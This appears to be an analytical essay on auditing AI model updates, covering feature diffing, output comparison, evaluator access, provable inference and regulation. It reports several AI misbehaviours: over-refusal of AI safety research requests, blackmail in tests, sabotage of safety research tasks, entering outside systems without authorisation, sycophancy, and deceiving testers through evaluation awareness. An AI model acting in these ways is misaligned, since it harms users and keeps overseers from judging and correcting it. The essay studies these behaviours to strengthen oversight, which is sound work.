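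Someone would still have to decide how large an effect is acceptable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but its risk ratings come down to judgment. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but asks what result would have crossed the threshold for biological risk. The same question applies to evaluation awareness. A rise from 30% to 40% can guide a release decision only if the developer has said in advance what it would do differently at 40%.

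### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also studied the internals of their own models, OpenAI in its work on the toxic persona feature and Google DeepMind in its work on detecting harmful requests. These were research projects rather than release assessments. The studies show that both companies have the skills and tools for a white-box audit, but not whether either uses such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

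## Whether feature differences capture what users notice

People who use a chatbot never see its activations. A new version matters to them if it changes the content of its answers, their tone, how reliable they are, or which requests the model refuses. It also matters how often they meet the change. For a single behavior, such as flattery, a rough measure is

$$U = \sum_k p_k\,\left|r_k^{\text{new}} - r_k^{\text{old}}\right|$$

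Here $p_k$ is the share of conversations of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is the rate of the behavior in them. Suppose users share their own ideas in 20% of conversations, and an update raises the rate of flattery in those conversations from 10% to 40%. The measure is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, so about 6 conversations in 100 change. Suppose the update also raises refusals of chemistry questions from 5% to 65%, but only 0.5% of conversations concern chemistry. The measure is then $0.005 \times 0.6 = 0.003$, or 3 conversations in 1,000.

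Most users would notice only the flattery, but a chemistry teacher would quickly notice the refusals. Auditors should therefore calculate the shares for particular groups as well as for all users. The measure also ignores severity, even though one bad answer to a person in crisis can matter more than a thousand flattering ones.

The size of a feature change does not directly measure what users notice. It depends on the text the auditor chose, which may not resemble users' conversations, and it leaves out how later layers use the feature. Suppose the probability of a refusal depends on a feature's strength $f$ as $1/(1+e^{-(f-6)})$. Raising $f$ from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.2% to 0.7%, which few users would notice, while raising it from 6 to 7 increases the probability from 50% to 73%. Both increases in $f$ would rank equally by change in activation.

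### The SimPO comparison

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to look for why people preferred one model to another. It compared the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with a variant trained further by SimPO, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred kind more likely. On LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the variant's rating was 20 points higher, or 15 points higher after the site corrected for style. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, so the preference was slight.

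The researchers first trained a crosscoder directly on the two chat models, as a developer comparing successive versions would, and found no features exclusive to either model. Most of the relative norms they examined lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and the differences were too subtle to interpret. They suspect that SimPO adjusts a model's existing behavior without adding new representations. If so, the voters were responding to a change that a search for exclusive features could not detect.

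They then compared each chat model with the base model, using a separate crosscoder for each pair. After latent scaling, they counted 113 features specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO variant. Claude 3 Opus described each feature from the texts that activated it most and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven classes. The researchers compared each category's share of the features:

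| Category or class | Chat model | SimPO variant | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.79% (2 features) | 4.49% (4) | +151.7% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% (7) | 8.99% (8) | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% (18) | 21.35% (19) | +32.8% |
| Model self-reference | 8.04% (9) | 4.49% (4) | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% (4) | 1.12% (1) | −68.5% |

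The paper gives only percentages, but these imply the counts, because the shares fit totals of 112 and 89 features, slightly below the published totals. The changes look much less impressive as counts. The 32.8% rise in safety is one extra feature in a smaller total, and the 151.7% rise in instruction following is two extra features. Paulo and Belrose found that most features fail to reappear when only the random seed changes, so a second run of either crosscoder could easily produce differences of this size.

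The feature counts also match the votes poorly. Instruction following had the largest percentage increase in features, but the variant's style-corrected rating on instruction-following prompts rose by only 8 points, compared with 27 for German and Chinese. Boughorbel and colleagues connect a fall in features for specialized tasks with weaker code and math. The math rating fell by 12 points, but the coding rating rose by 6. Ratings in Japanese and Korean fell with no corresponding change in the features, perhaps because the crosscoders' training text contained little of either language.

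The researchers did not steer with the features or test the behaviors that the categories describe, and they acknowledge that they cannot show what caused the differences in performance. The variant lost three of four features for detecting hallucinations, which is a reason to test whether it invents more facts but not evidence that it does. A more direct check would be to run a dictionary over both responses in each vote and find which features predict the winner.

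### Starting from the answers

Some methods compare two models' responses and need no access to either network. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

In the first method, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads both responses to each prompt and lists how they differ. Software then groups similar differences, and Gemini summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The method keeps a group only if at least 65% of its differences attribute the trait to the same model.

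The second method applies a sparse autoencoder to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it processes the prompts and the two compared models' responses. The method picks the features that fire on many more of one model's responses than the other's, and a language model then turns these features into hypotheses. The features describe the text that users see, so they contain no information about how either model produced it.

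To check the hypotheses, a judge model read pairs of responses to 500 new prompts, without knowing which model each hypothesis favored. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the behavior was stronger in the predicted model on prompt $i$, −1 if it was stronger in the other, and 0 if the judge could not choose. For $n$ prompts,

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|\{i : J_i = 1\}|}{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}$$

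Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference that appears in 10% of conversations and always points to the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every conversation and points to the right model 55% of the time. A user would occasionally see a clear change from the first, but might never notice the second. Because the prompts came from real users, the frequency also approximates how often people would encounter a difference.

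The researchers compared three pairs of models. Two pairs each consisted of an ordinary chat model and an altered copy. One copy was a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and the other was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair came from a real update and consisted of a stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview. The table gives the accuracy and then the frequency of some of the hypotheses.

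| Difference | Language model's descriptions | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Qwen gives harmful advice | 100%, 3.4% | 96.5%, 17.2% |
| Altered Qwen gives much shorter answers | 94.2%, 82.6% | not found |
| Altered Qwen invents facts | 71.3%, 39.1% | not found |
| Gemini preview uses more tables | 96.5%, 11.4% | 95.7%, 9.2% |
| Gemini preview uses more mathematical notation | found only indirectly | 78.7%, 18.8% |
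| Altered Gemma assumes the user is a woman | not found | not found |

The two methods performed about equally well overall, but the language model's descriptions were closer to what a person would say. It described the Gemini preview as organizing information in tables, while the features showed more vertical bars and hyphens. The features also missed the most obvious change in the altered Qwen model, whose average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. When other language models rated how interesting each hypothesis was, the one about shorter answers scored only 1.67 out of 5. Such ratings are a poor guide to what users would notice.

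Both methods had an average accuracy above 87% on the altered models, but on the real update to Gemini, accuracy was 63% for the descriptions and 72% for the features, where guessing would give 50%. Some findings were still well supported. For example, a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Finer comparisons tend to find differences that matter less to users. Kempf and colleagues looked for the exact tokens on which the two Gemini versions disagreed most and mainly found formatting habits, such as using one dollar sign or two around an equation. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for contexts in which one model predicts text better than another. Its examples include "were" in "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. These differences may be real, but hardly anyone would notice them in a conversation.

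### An assumption that ordinary prompts did not reveal

The altered Gemma model is a case where methods based on outputs fail. The training had succeeded, and when asked what to wear to a wedding, the model answered as if the user were a woman. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out such an assumption. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 responses to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. Another 513 prompts, picked from nearly 20,000 for their relevance to gender, gave the same result.

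The difference therefore hardly affected the average user, but it could spoil the answer for a man asking for advice on clothes. The researchers think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. Even with that access, an auditor would need text that activates the relevant feature.

### Would a feature comparison have caught the GPT-4o update?

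Nobody has published a comparison of GPT-4o's features before and after the sycophantic update, and outsiders cannot make one without the weights, so we can only guess whether the feature differences would match what users noticed.

The dictionary might not have contained a feature for sycophancy. Jiralerspong and Bricken derived a sycophancy direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using their crosscoder, then compared it with all 131,072 crosscoder features. The closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.38. The shared features still captured at least part of the concept. When the researchers took those closest to the direction, combined the matching directions in Qwen, and added the result to Qwen's activations, Qwen became sycophantic too. With a dictionary like this one, an update that increased flattery might produce small rises in several features, none of them labeled "sycophancy".

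The reader of the comparison would have needed suitable text, such as conversations in which people shared plans, doubts and grievances. OpenAI's A/B test probably produced many of these. The reader would also have had to recognize a rise in warmth or agreement as a possible problem. This is harder than it seems in hindsight, because a developer may want a warmer model, and because such a feature can rise without an increase in sycophancy. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the feature for accommodating responses rose while sycophancy fell. Knowing that the GPT-4o update included a new reward for thumbs-up ratings would have helped, because that reward was a reason to expect flattery.

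The reader would then have needed test questions to measure how often the new version flattered people. Without that measurement, the feature list would have been another vague warning, like the one from OpenAI's own experts.

Asking a language model to compare the two versions' answers would probably have worked better, because the flattery was in the text and common enough for the problem to be clear within days. In Kempf and colleagues' test, this method found harmful advice that appeared in only 3.4% of pairs. But this is also a guess, and if the model making the comparison tended to flatter too, it might have described the new version as supportive.

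### Different products from the same weights

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, so the differences users notice come from Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that these include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers and the user is notified. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default instead, according to Anthropic's system card.

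At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But Anthropic had set them to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have gotten answers from the older model, Opus 4.8, most of the time. In an audit designed to provoke misuse, Opus 4.8 took over in more than half of the conversations.

These safeguards can affect unrelated work. Anthropic released version 5.1 in the same two forms, and the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened on some tasks, although the test covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller.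 According to paddo, some users had already decided in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, when a classifier was actually passing their hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The fallback can also make the product less safe than the network an auditor examines. In one test of attacks on Fable 5.1, the fallback model wrote the response in every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one.

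System prompts are another source of differences. Anthropic measured how often its models responded appropriately in long conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Without a system prompt | In the Claude.ai app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |

Fable 5 ranks last without a system prompt and first in the app. It improves by 38 points, well beyond the margins of error, which are as large as 14 points. A comparison of activations could detect the prompt's effect if the auditor ran the model with the app's prompt. It could not detect the fallback by examining Fable 5, because a different model writes those answers.

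Fable 5 briefly had a safeguard that would have been even harder for users to notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would use methods such as altered prompts and steering vectors to limit the model's help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this safeguard within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. An auditor could have found the steering by recording activations from the service that customers used, but not by studying a stored copy of the model.

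### What features can add

Comparing outputs reveals a difference only if it appears in a sampled response. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a behavior, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Comparing activations on the same prompts is no better if the relevant feature fires only on the trigger. Features help with rare triggers when training has also changed the model's activations on other text.

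Tests of averaged activation differences and of Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder showed that narrow training often leaves such traces. There is less evidence from models that nobody had altered for a test. The best example is still the feature for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Users could certainly notice those refusals, and a few requests for song lyrics might have revealed them, but someone would have had to think of making those requests.

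Features can also suggest why a model behaves as it does. When a model describes a missing image, the developer's choice of fix depends on whether the model detected that the image was missing, even though the user won't care. The evidence that features identify causes correctly is mixed. They explained why the model in the auditing game put chocolate in recipes, but that cause was planted, and interpretability tools did not help with the natural behaviors that Karvonen and colleagues studied.

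Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the behavior of interest, which requires already knowing what that behavior is. A feature comparison could remove that requirement. An auditor could take the features that changed most, search real conversations for those where these features fire, and have both versions of the model respond to them. The share of such conversations would estimate $p_k$, and comparing the two sets of responses would show whether $r_k$ had changed. For the altered Gemma model, this search might have found the questions about wedding clothes if its dictionary had a feature for the user's gender.

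## Whether outside auditors can check and use the evidence

To find conversations in which a changed feature fires, an auditor needs the weights of both model versions, a feature dictionary and a large set of real conversations. The developer's researchers can get all of these. An outside auditor usually has none of them, and also has to convince readers who cannot repeat the work. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit doesn't make a company accountable by itself. It produces information that others must act on, and a company can dispute that information more easily if the method is weak.

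### What an auditor needs from a feature

An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, so a list of the features that changed most is not enough if readers are left to interpret it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is built around numbered claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. That claim rests partly on the company's alignment assessment, so an auditor can ask what assessment result would have counted against the claim.

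A feature list like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is hard to check because it would have been consistent with either a rise or a fall in sycophancy. A developer could make a narrower, checkable claim, for example that suppressing the feature for accommodating responses reduces flattery on 500 specified conversations by at least 10 percentage points more than suppressing random features does.

The test also has to be capable of finding the flaw. Without the training data, agents using a natural language autoencoder found a planted objective in at most 15% of attempts. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a similar flaw, and the method never raises a false alarm. After one attempt that finds nothing, the chance is still

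$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 8.6\%.$$

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how well the alignment assessment could detect misbehavior. The model's awareness that it was being tested might have weakened the results, and the assessment had missed some mild misbehavior. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an auditor doesn't have before release.

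Other people should also be able to reproduce the result. Anyone with the same activations and dictionary can recompute a feature's strength. Finding the feature again by training a new dictionary is harder, because many features don't reappear even when only the random seed changes. For outsiders to check a feature comparison, a developer would therefore have to share the text, layer, dictionary and labeling method as well as the activations.

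Published results fall well short of this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the center for AI security and safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public service doesn't offer. Similar practices were common at the other companies, and Anthropic disclosed more than they did about comparisons with other models and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

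Simula's researchers studied the documents and did not test the models. Their criticism applies even more strongly to features. An outsider with enough money could at least attempt a similar benchmark on the public model, but could not analyze its features because the public service does not return activations.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Under the scoring rules, a 6 means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model makes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common the awareness was, and that the card offers little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behavior. Outsiders could rescore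 the readouts if they had them, but otherwise they can only ask Anthropic to explain.

### Levels of access

Each method needs a certain kind of access, and a comparison needs it for both versions.

| Access | What it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Test prompts, comparing two versions' answers | Anything the prompts don't bring out |
| Written reasoning and token scores | Counting stated suspicions of a test, logit diff amplification | Anything the model represents but doesn't write |
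| Activations on chosen text | Probes, sparse autoencoders, crosscoders, diff-SAEs, averaged differences | Steering and patching |
| Weights | Steering, patching, further training, building a natural language autoencoder | Which training examples caused a behavior |
| Training data | Searching for a behavior's source; with the weights, stage-wise diffing | How the model behaves in use |

An auditor who had only activations could find a difference between two versions of a model but could not test whether it affects the model's behavior. A developer could allow such tests without handing over the weights by running the auditor's steering experiments on its own servers and returning the responses. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had run the experiments as asked.

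Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient because such tests can miss failures and reveal little about their causes. White-box access would let auditors search for failures more efficiently, study the mechanisms behind them and retrain the model. As an example of retraining, Diakopoulos says an auditor with the weights can check whether fine-tuning undoes a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's internal findings.

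More recent evidence is mixed. Models' awareness of being evaluated has strengthened the case against relying on their outputs. But the most successful tools in AuditBench were black-box, and the successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had access to the training data. So far, the evidence supports the case for outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, more than the case for looking at activations.

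### What outside evaluators received in 2026

METR's work on the Claude models shows the kind of access an evaluator could typically expect. In June, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 through an API, an interface that lets software send prompts and receive responses. Anthropic supplied a little extra information about the model's capabilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

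In September, METR had 10 business days of API access to Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR again relied on API access, a questionnaire and an interview. METR worked under an unpaid agreement in both cases, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

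These evaluations tested whether the models could speed up AI research. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, which was also based on 10 business days of API access, METR said it had not tried to assess the model's alignment. METR's involvement is therefore not an independent check on what Anthropic found inside its models.

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment using only the company's internal version of the August report, and called the review relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback without altering its conclusions. A reviewer with this kind of access can judge whether the conclusions follow from the reported measurements, but cannot check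 the measurements.

Government testers have also contributed mainly behavioral evidence. Anthropic's system card included the UK AI Security Institute's test results for Mythos 5. The model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which the institute could establish from the model's behavior without reading its activations. Simula highlights this result and criticizes Anthropic for placing such regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

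Outsiders have mostly studied the internals of models whose weights anyone can download. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the copyright feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B only after OpenAI released the model. There is still no well-documented case of an outsider using features to examine a leading closed model before its release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

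Anthropic can still keep evidence from the public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, but most readers still have to trust evidence they cannot see.

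Deeper access does seem to produce more pointed disagreement. METR also wrote a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

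Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems, and disclosed them in July. Only while assembling material for METR did the company notice that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

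OpenAI began a narrower program in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four partners. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, so its part of the program is the most likely to involve a closed model's internals. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviors such as deception and reward hacking. The review should help show whether a bad model can fail those evaluations.

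OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's new safety program as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the program falls short of the promise.

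Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on what it may see. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them, and it insisted on the right to explain publicly how its access was limited. That right already looks useful, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in early December that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

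Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no common standard yet covers what embedded evaluators may see, how they report or who pays them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. However much access an evaluator has, it has a reason to go easy on a developer if its business depends on that developer's goodwill.

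### Proving which model the auditor examined

Even a perfect audit is of limited use if the company then releases a different model. Developers evaluate several snapshots, and a dictionary trained on one may describe another less well. Auditors can't always tell from a snapshot's name how it relates to the released model. METR, for example, calls the snapshot it tested for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation "Model 3 Early" in its reports.

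An auditor working at the company could compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that holds the weights, and later compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. The hashes would differ if the company had changed even one weight, but also if it had only compressed the weights to save memory. Customers could not make the comparison themselves.

Cryptographic proofs could help with this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that works in three steps:

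1. The provider publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. It answers a request and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights.
3. The customer or auditor checks the proof against the commitment.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and then covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs has an overhead of about 72 times the compute needed to run the model normally.

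Proving every answer would take far too much computation, but an auditor could check a sample. Proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computation. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 300 random proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would have to choose the requests after receiving the answers, because a provider that knew which requests would be checked could use the correct model only for those.

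A proof about the weights would not show that the system prompt and safeguards were the same as in the audit, unless it covered them too. It also would not show whether the audit was any good. The software still needs checking, because Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match exactly.

In principle, the same approach could cover a probe, because a probe adds only a small computation. A developer could then prove, without revealing the model's weights, that a published probe score came from the released model. The auditor would still need to know whether the probe measured what its name suggests.

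### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It also allows the European Commission to request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission might also be able to request access to the model's activations under this power.

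The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories should run rigorous evaluations that others can reproduce. They should bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. After release, outside evaluators should get free access to the most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning. These terms would support good gray-box testing, but they don't guarantee access to the activations.

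California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to involve outside evaluators or to examine a model's internal features. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

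### Secrecy and partial remedies

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and detailed information about training could help competitors or malicious users. Attackers also target evaluators, and METR disclosed two such incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the theft of an unreleased model's weights would have been far more serious.

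This is a good argument against sending weights to every auditor, but a weaker one against letting auditors use them on the company's premises. An evaluator at a supervised workstation could choose the text, run a dictionary on both versions and steer with the features that changed, without taking the weights or activations home. The developer could check the results for secrets before the evaluator took them away. To keep the developer from using that check to block findings, the evaluator would need the right to tell the public what limits applied, as METR and Apollo negotiated.

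Publishing the evidence could expose trade secrets, because a list of changed features could reveal what a company had trained its model to do. A second evaluator could instead repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality rules, using a new feature dictionary and without seeing the first evaluator's results. The public would then learn whether the two evaluators agreed, even if it never saw the features.

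Auditors can practice and test their tools on open-weight models without anyone's permission. Researchers have published dictionaries for some of these models, and AuditBench provides 56 models with known flaws. Tests on such models can show how often a method misses a flaw or raises a false alarm, but the rates may be different for a larger closed model. To measure the rates for a closed model, an auditor could ask its developer to plant flaws in some copies and leave others unchanged. The auditor would then examine all the copies under supervision, without knowing which ones have planted flaws.

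## What a feature difference can justify in a release decision

A developer that finds a worrying feature difference shortly before a release can investigate further, delay the release or change the training. If it investigates and finds nothing serious, it can cite that result as evidence that the model is safe.

| Use | What the evidence has to show | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating further | This difference is a better lead than a random one | Hours or days of work |
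| Delaying the release | A serious flaw is likely enough to be worth the wait | Lost time and income |
| Correcting the training | What caused the problem | The flaw remains but is harder to detect |
| Supporting a claim of safety | The check would probably have found a serious flaw | A dangerous model reaches users |

Uses lower in the table generally need stronger evidence, but weak evidence can justify a delay if the possible harm is large. Let $p$ be the probability of a flaw, $H$ the harm from releasing a flawed model and $D$ the harm from waiting. If the developer would find and fix the flaw during the delay, waiting is worthwhile when $pH > D$. When $H$ is 50 times $D$, any chance of a flaw above 2% is enough. Even near-certainty that a model puts too many tables in its answers would not justify waiting a day, because the harm is so small.

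A correction can also need less evidence than a delay. The faulty file-deletion task in Mythos Preview's training, for example, was worth fixing whatever the guilt feature did. Changing the model's general behavior is riskier, because a fix that misses the cause may only hide the symptom. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a fix for excessive refusals of requests about AI safety research. Staff first showed that certain styles of prompt were causing the refusals, then corrected an imbalance in the training data. Fixing a tendency to blackmail people in tests took several months. Anthropic left some other problems alone, including unwanted whistleblowing, because it had not studied their causes closely enough. A list of changed features can suggest a cause, but developers still have to confirm it before they change the training.

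A claim of safety needs a different kind of evidence, because it depends on what the check did not find. Even a perfect understanding of one feature reveals little about the features nobody examined, so the developer has to know how often its check misses a flaw.

### Amodei's case for an internal test

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, argues for making an internal check part of release testing. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

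1. Training can produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, even if nobody intended it.
2. The model's behavior in tests may not reveal this, because a deceptive model can also deceive its testers.
3. The model's internal activity contains evidence of deception that is harder to fake.
4. Researchers can learn to read this evidence well enough, and soon enough, to detect most serious problems.
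5. Developers should therefore make internal checks a formal part of testing their most capable models.

Amodei compares relying on a model's behavior to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might be informative, but nobody would depend on them. The comparison has become more persuasive as models have gotten better at recognizing tests.

The claim that researchers can learn to interpret the evidence in time is the hardest to defend. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei bet strongly in an essay that it would become a dependable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. But he also estimated in that essay that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The roughly 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of that.

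Amodei (2026) still gives internal checks an important role in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In this later account, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he now calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor" because it rejects black-box methods as unreliable when interpretability has equally deep problems. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. Proving that something is absent is harder still. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception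 may have missed one, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and so exclude any hidden deception. Another replied that they knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Nanda added that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction may carry information that its readable features don't reveal, so running only the "understood" part might not exclude all hidden deception.

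Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Black-box testers can read a model's written reasoning, edit that reasoning so the model proceeds as if it had ruled out a test, or question several copies separately and compare their answers. Examining the model's internals might catch something that all of these methods miss. The podcaster Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda considers the field's most ambitious hopes probably dead.

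Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they first appear to. Nanda wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, then added a correction saying that Amodei's essay doesn't go that far. Both accept that behavior alone is weak evidence about a capable deceiver, and both want internal checks, but they disagree about how reliable those checks can become. Amodei hopes to detect most problems, whereas Nanda, who is thinking of systems far smarter than people, suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A check could therefore meet Amodei's standard and still fall far short of Nanda's.

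One commenter pointed out that companies put much more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into a model organism, so a commercial model's answers may be a worse guide to its internal state. Black-box methods could therefore perform better in auditing games than in real audits, which is a reason to examine a model's internals.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

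The value of a check depends on how common flaws are, how often it catches them and how often it raises a false alarm. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 5% of candidate models have a serious hidden flaw. The check catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 have the flaw, and the check catches 30 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models. The chance that a flagged model is flawed is

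$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{30}{30 + 95} = 24\%.$$

The check passes the other 875 models, 20 of which are flawed, so

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{20}{20 + 855} \approx 2.3\%.$$

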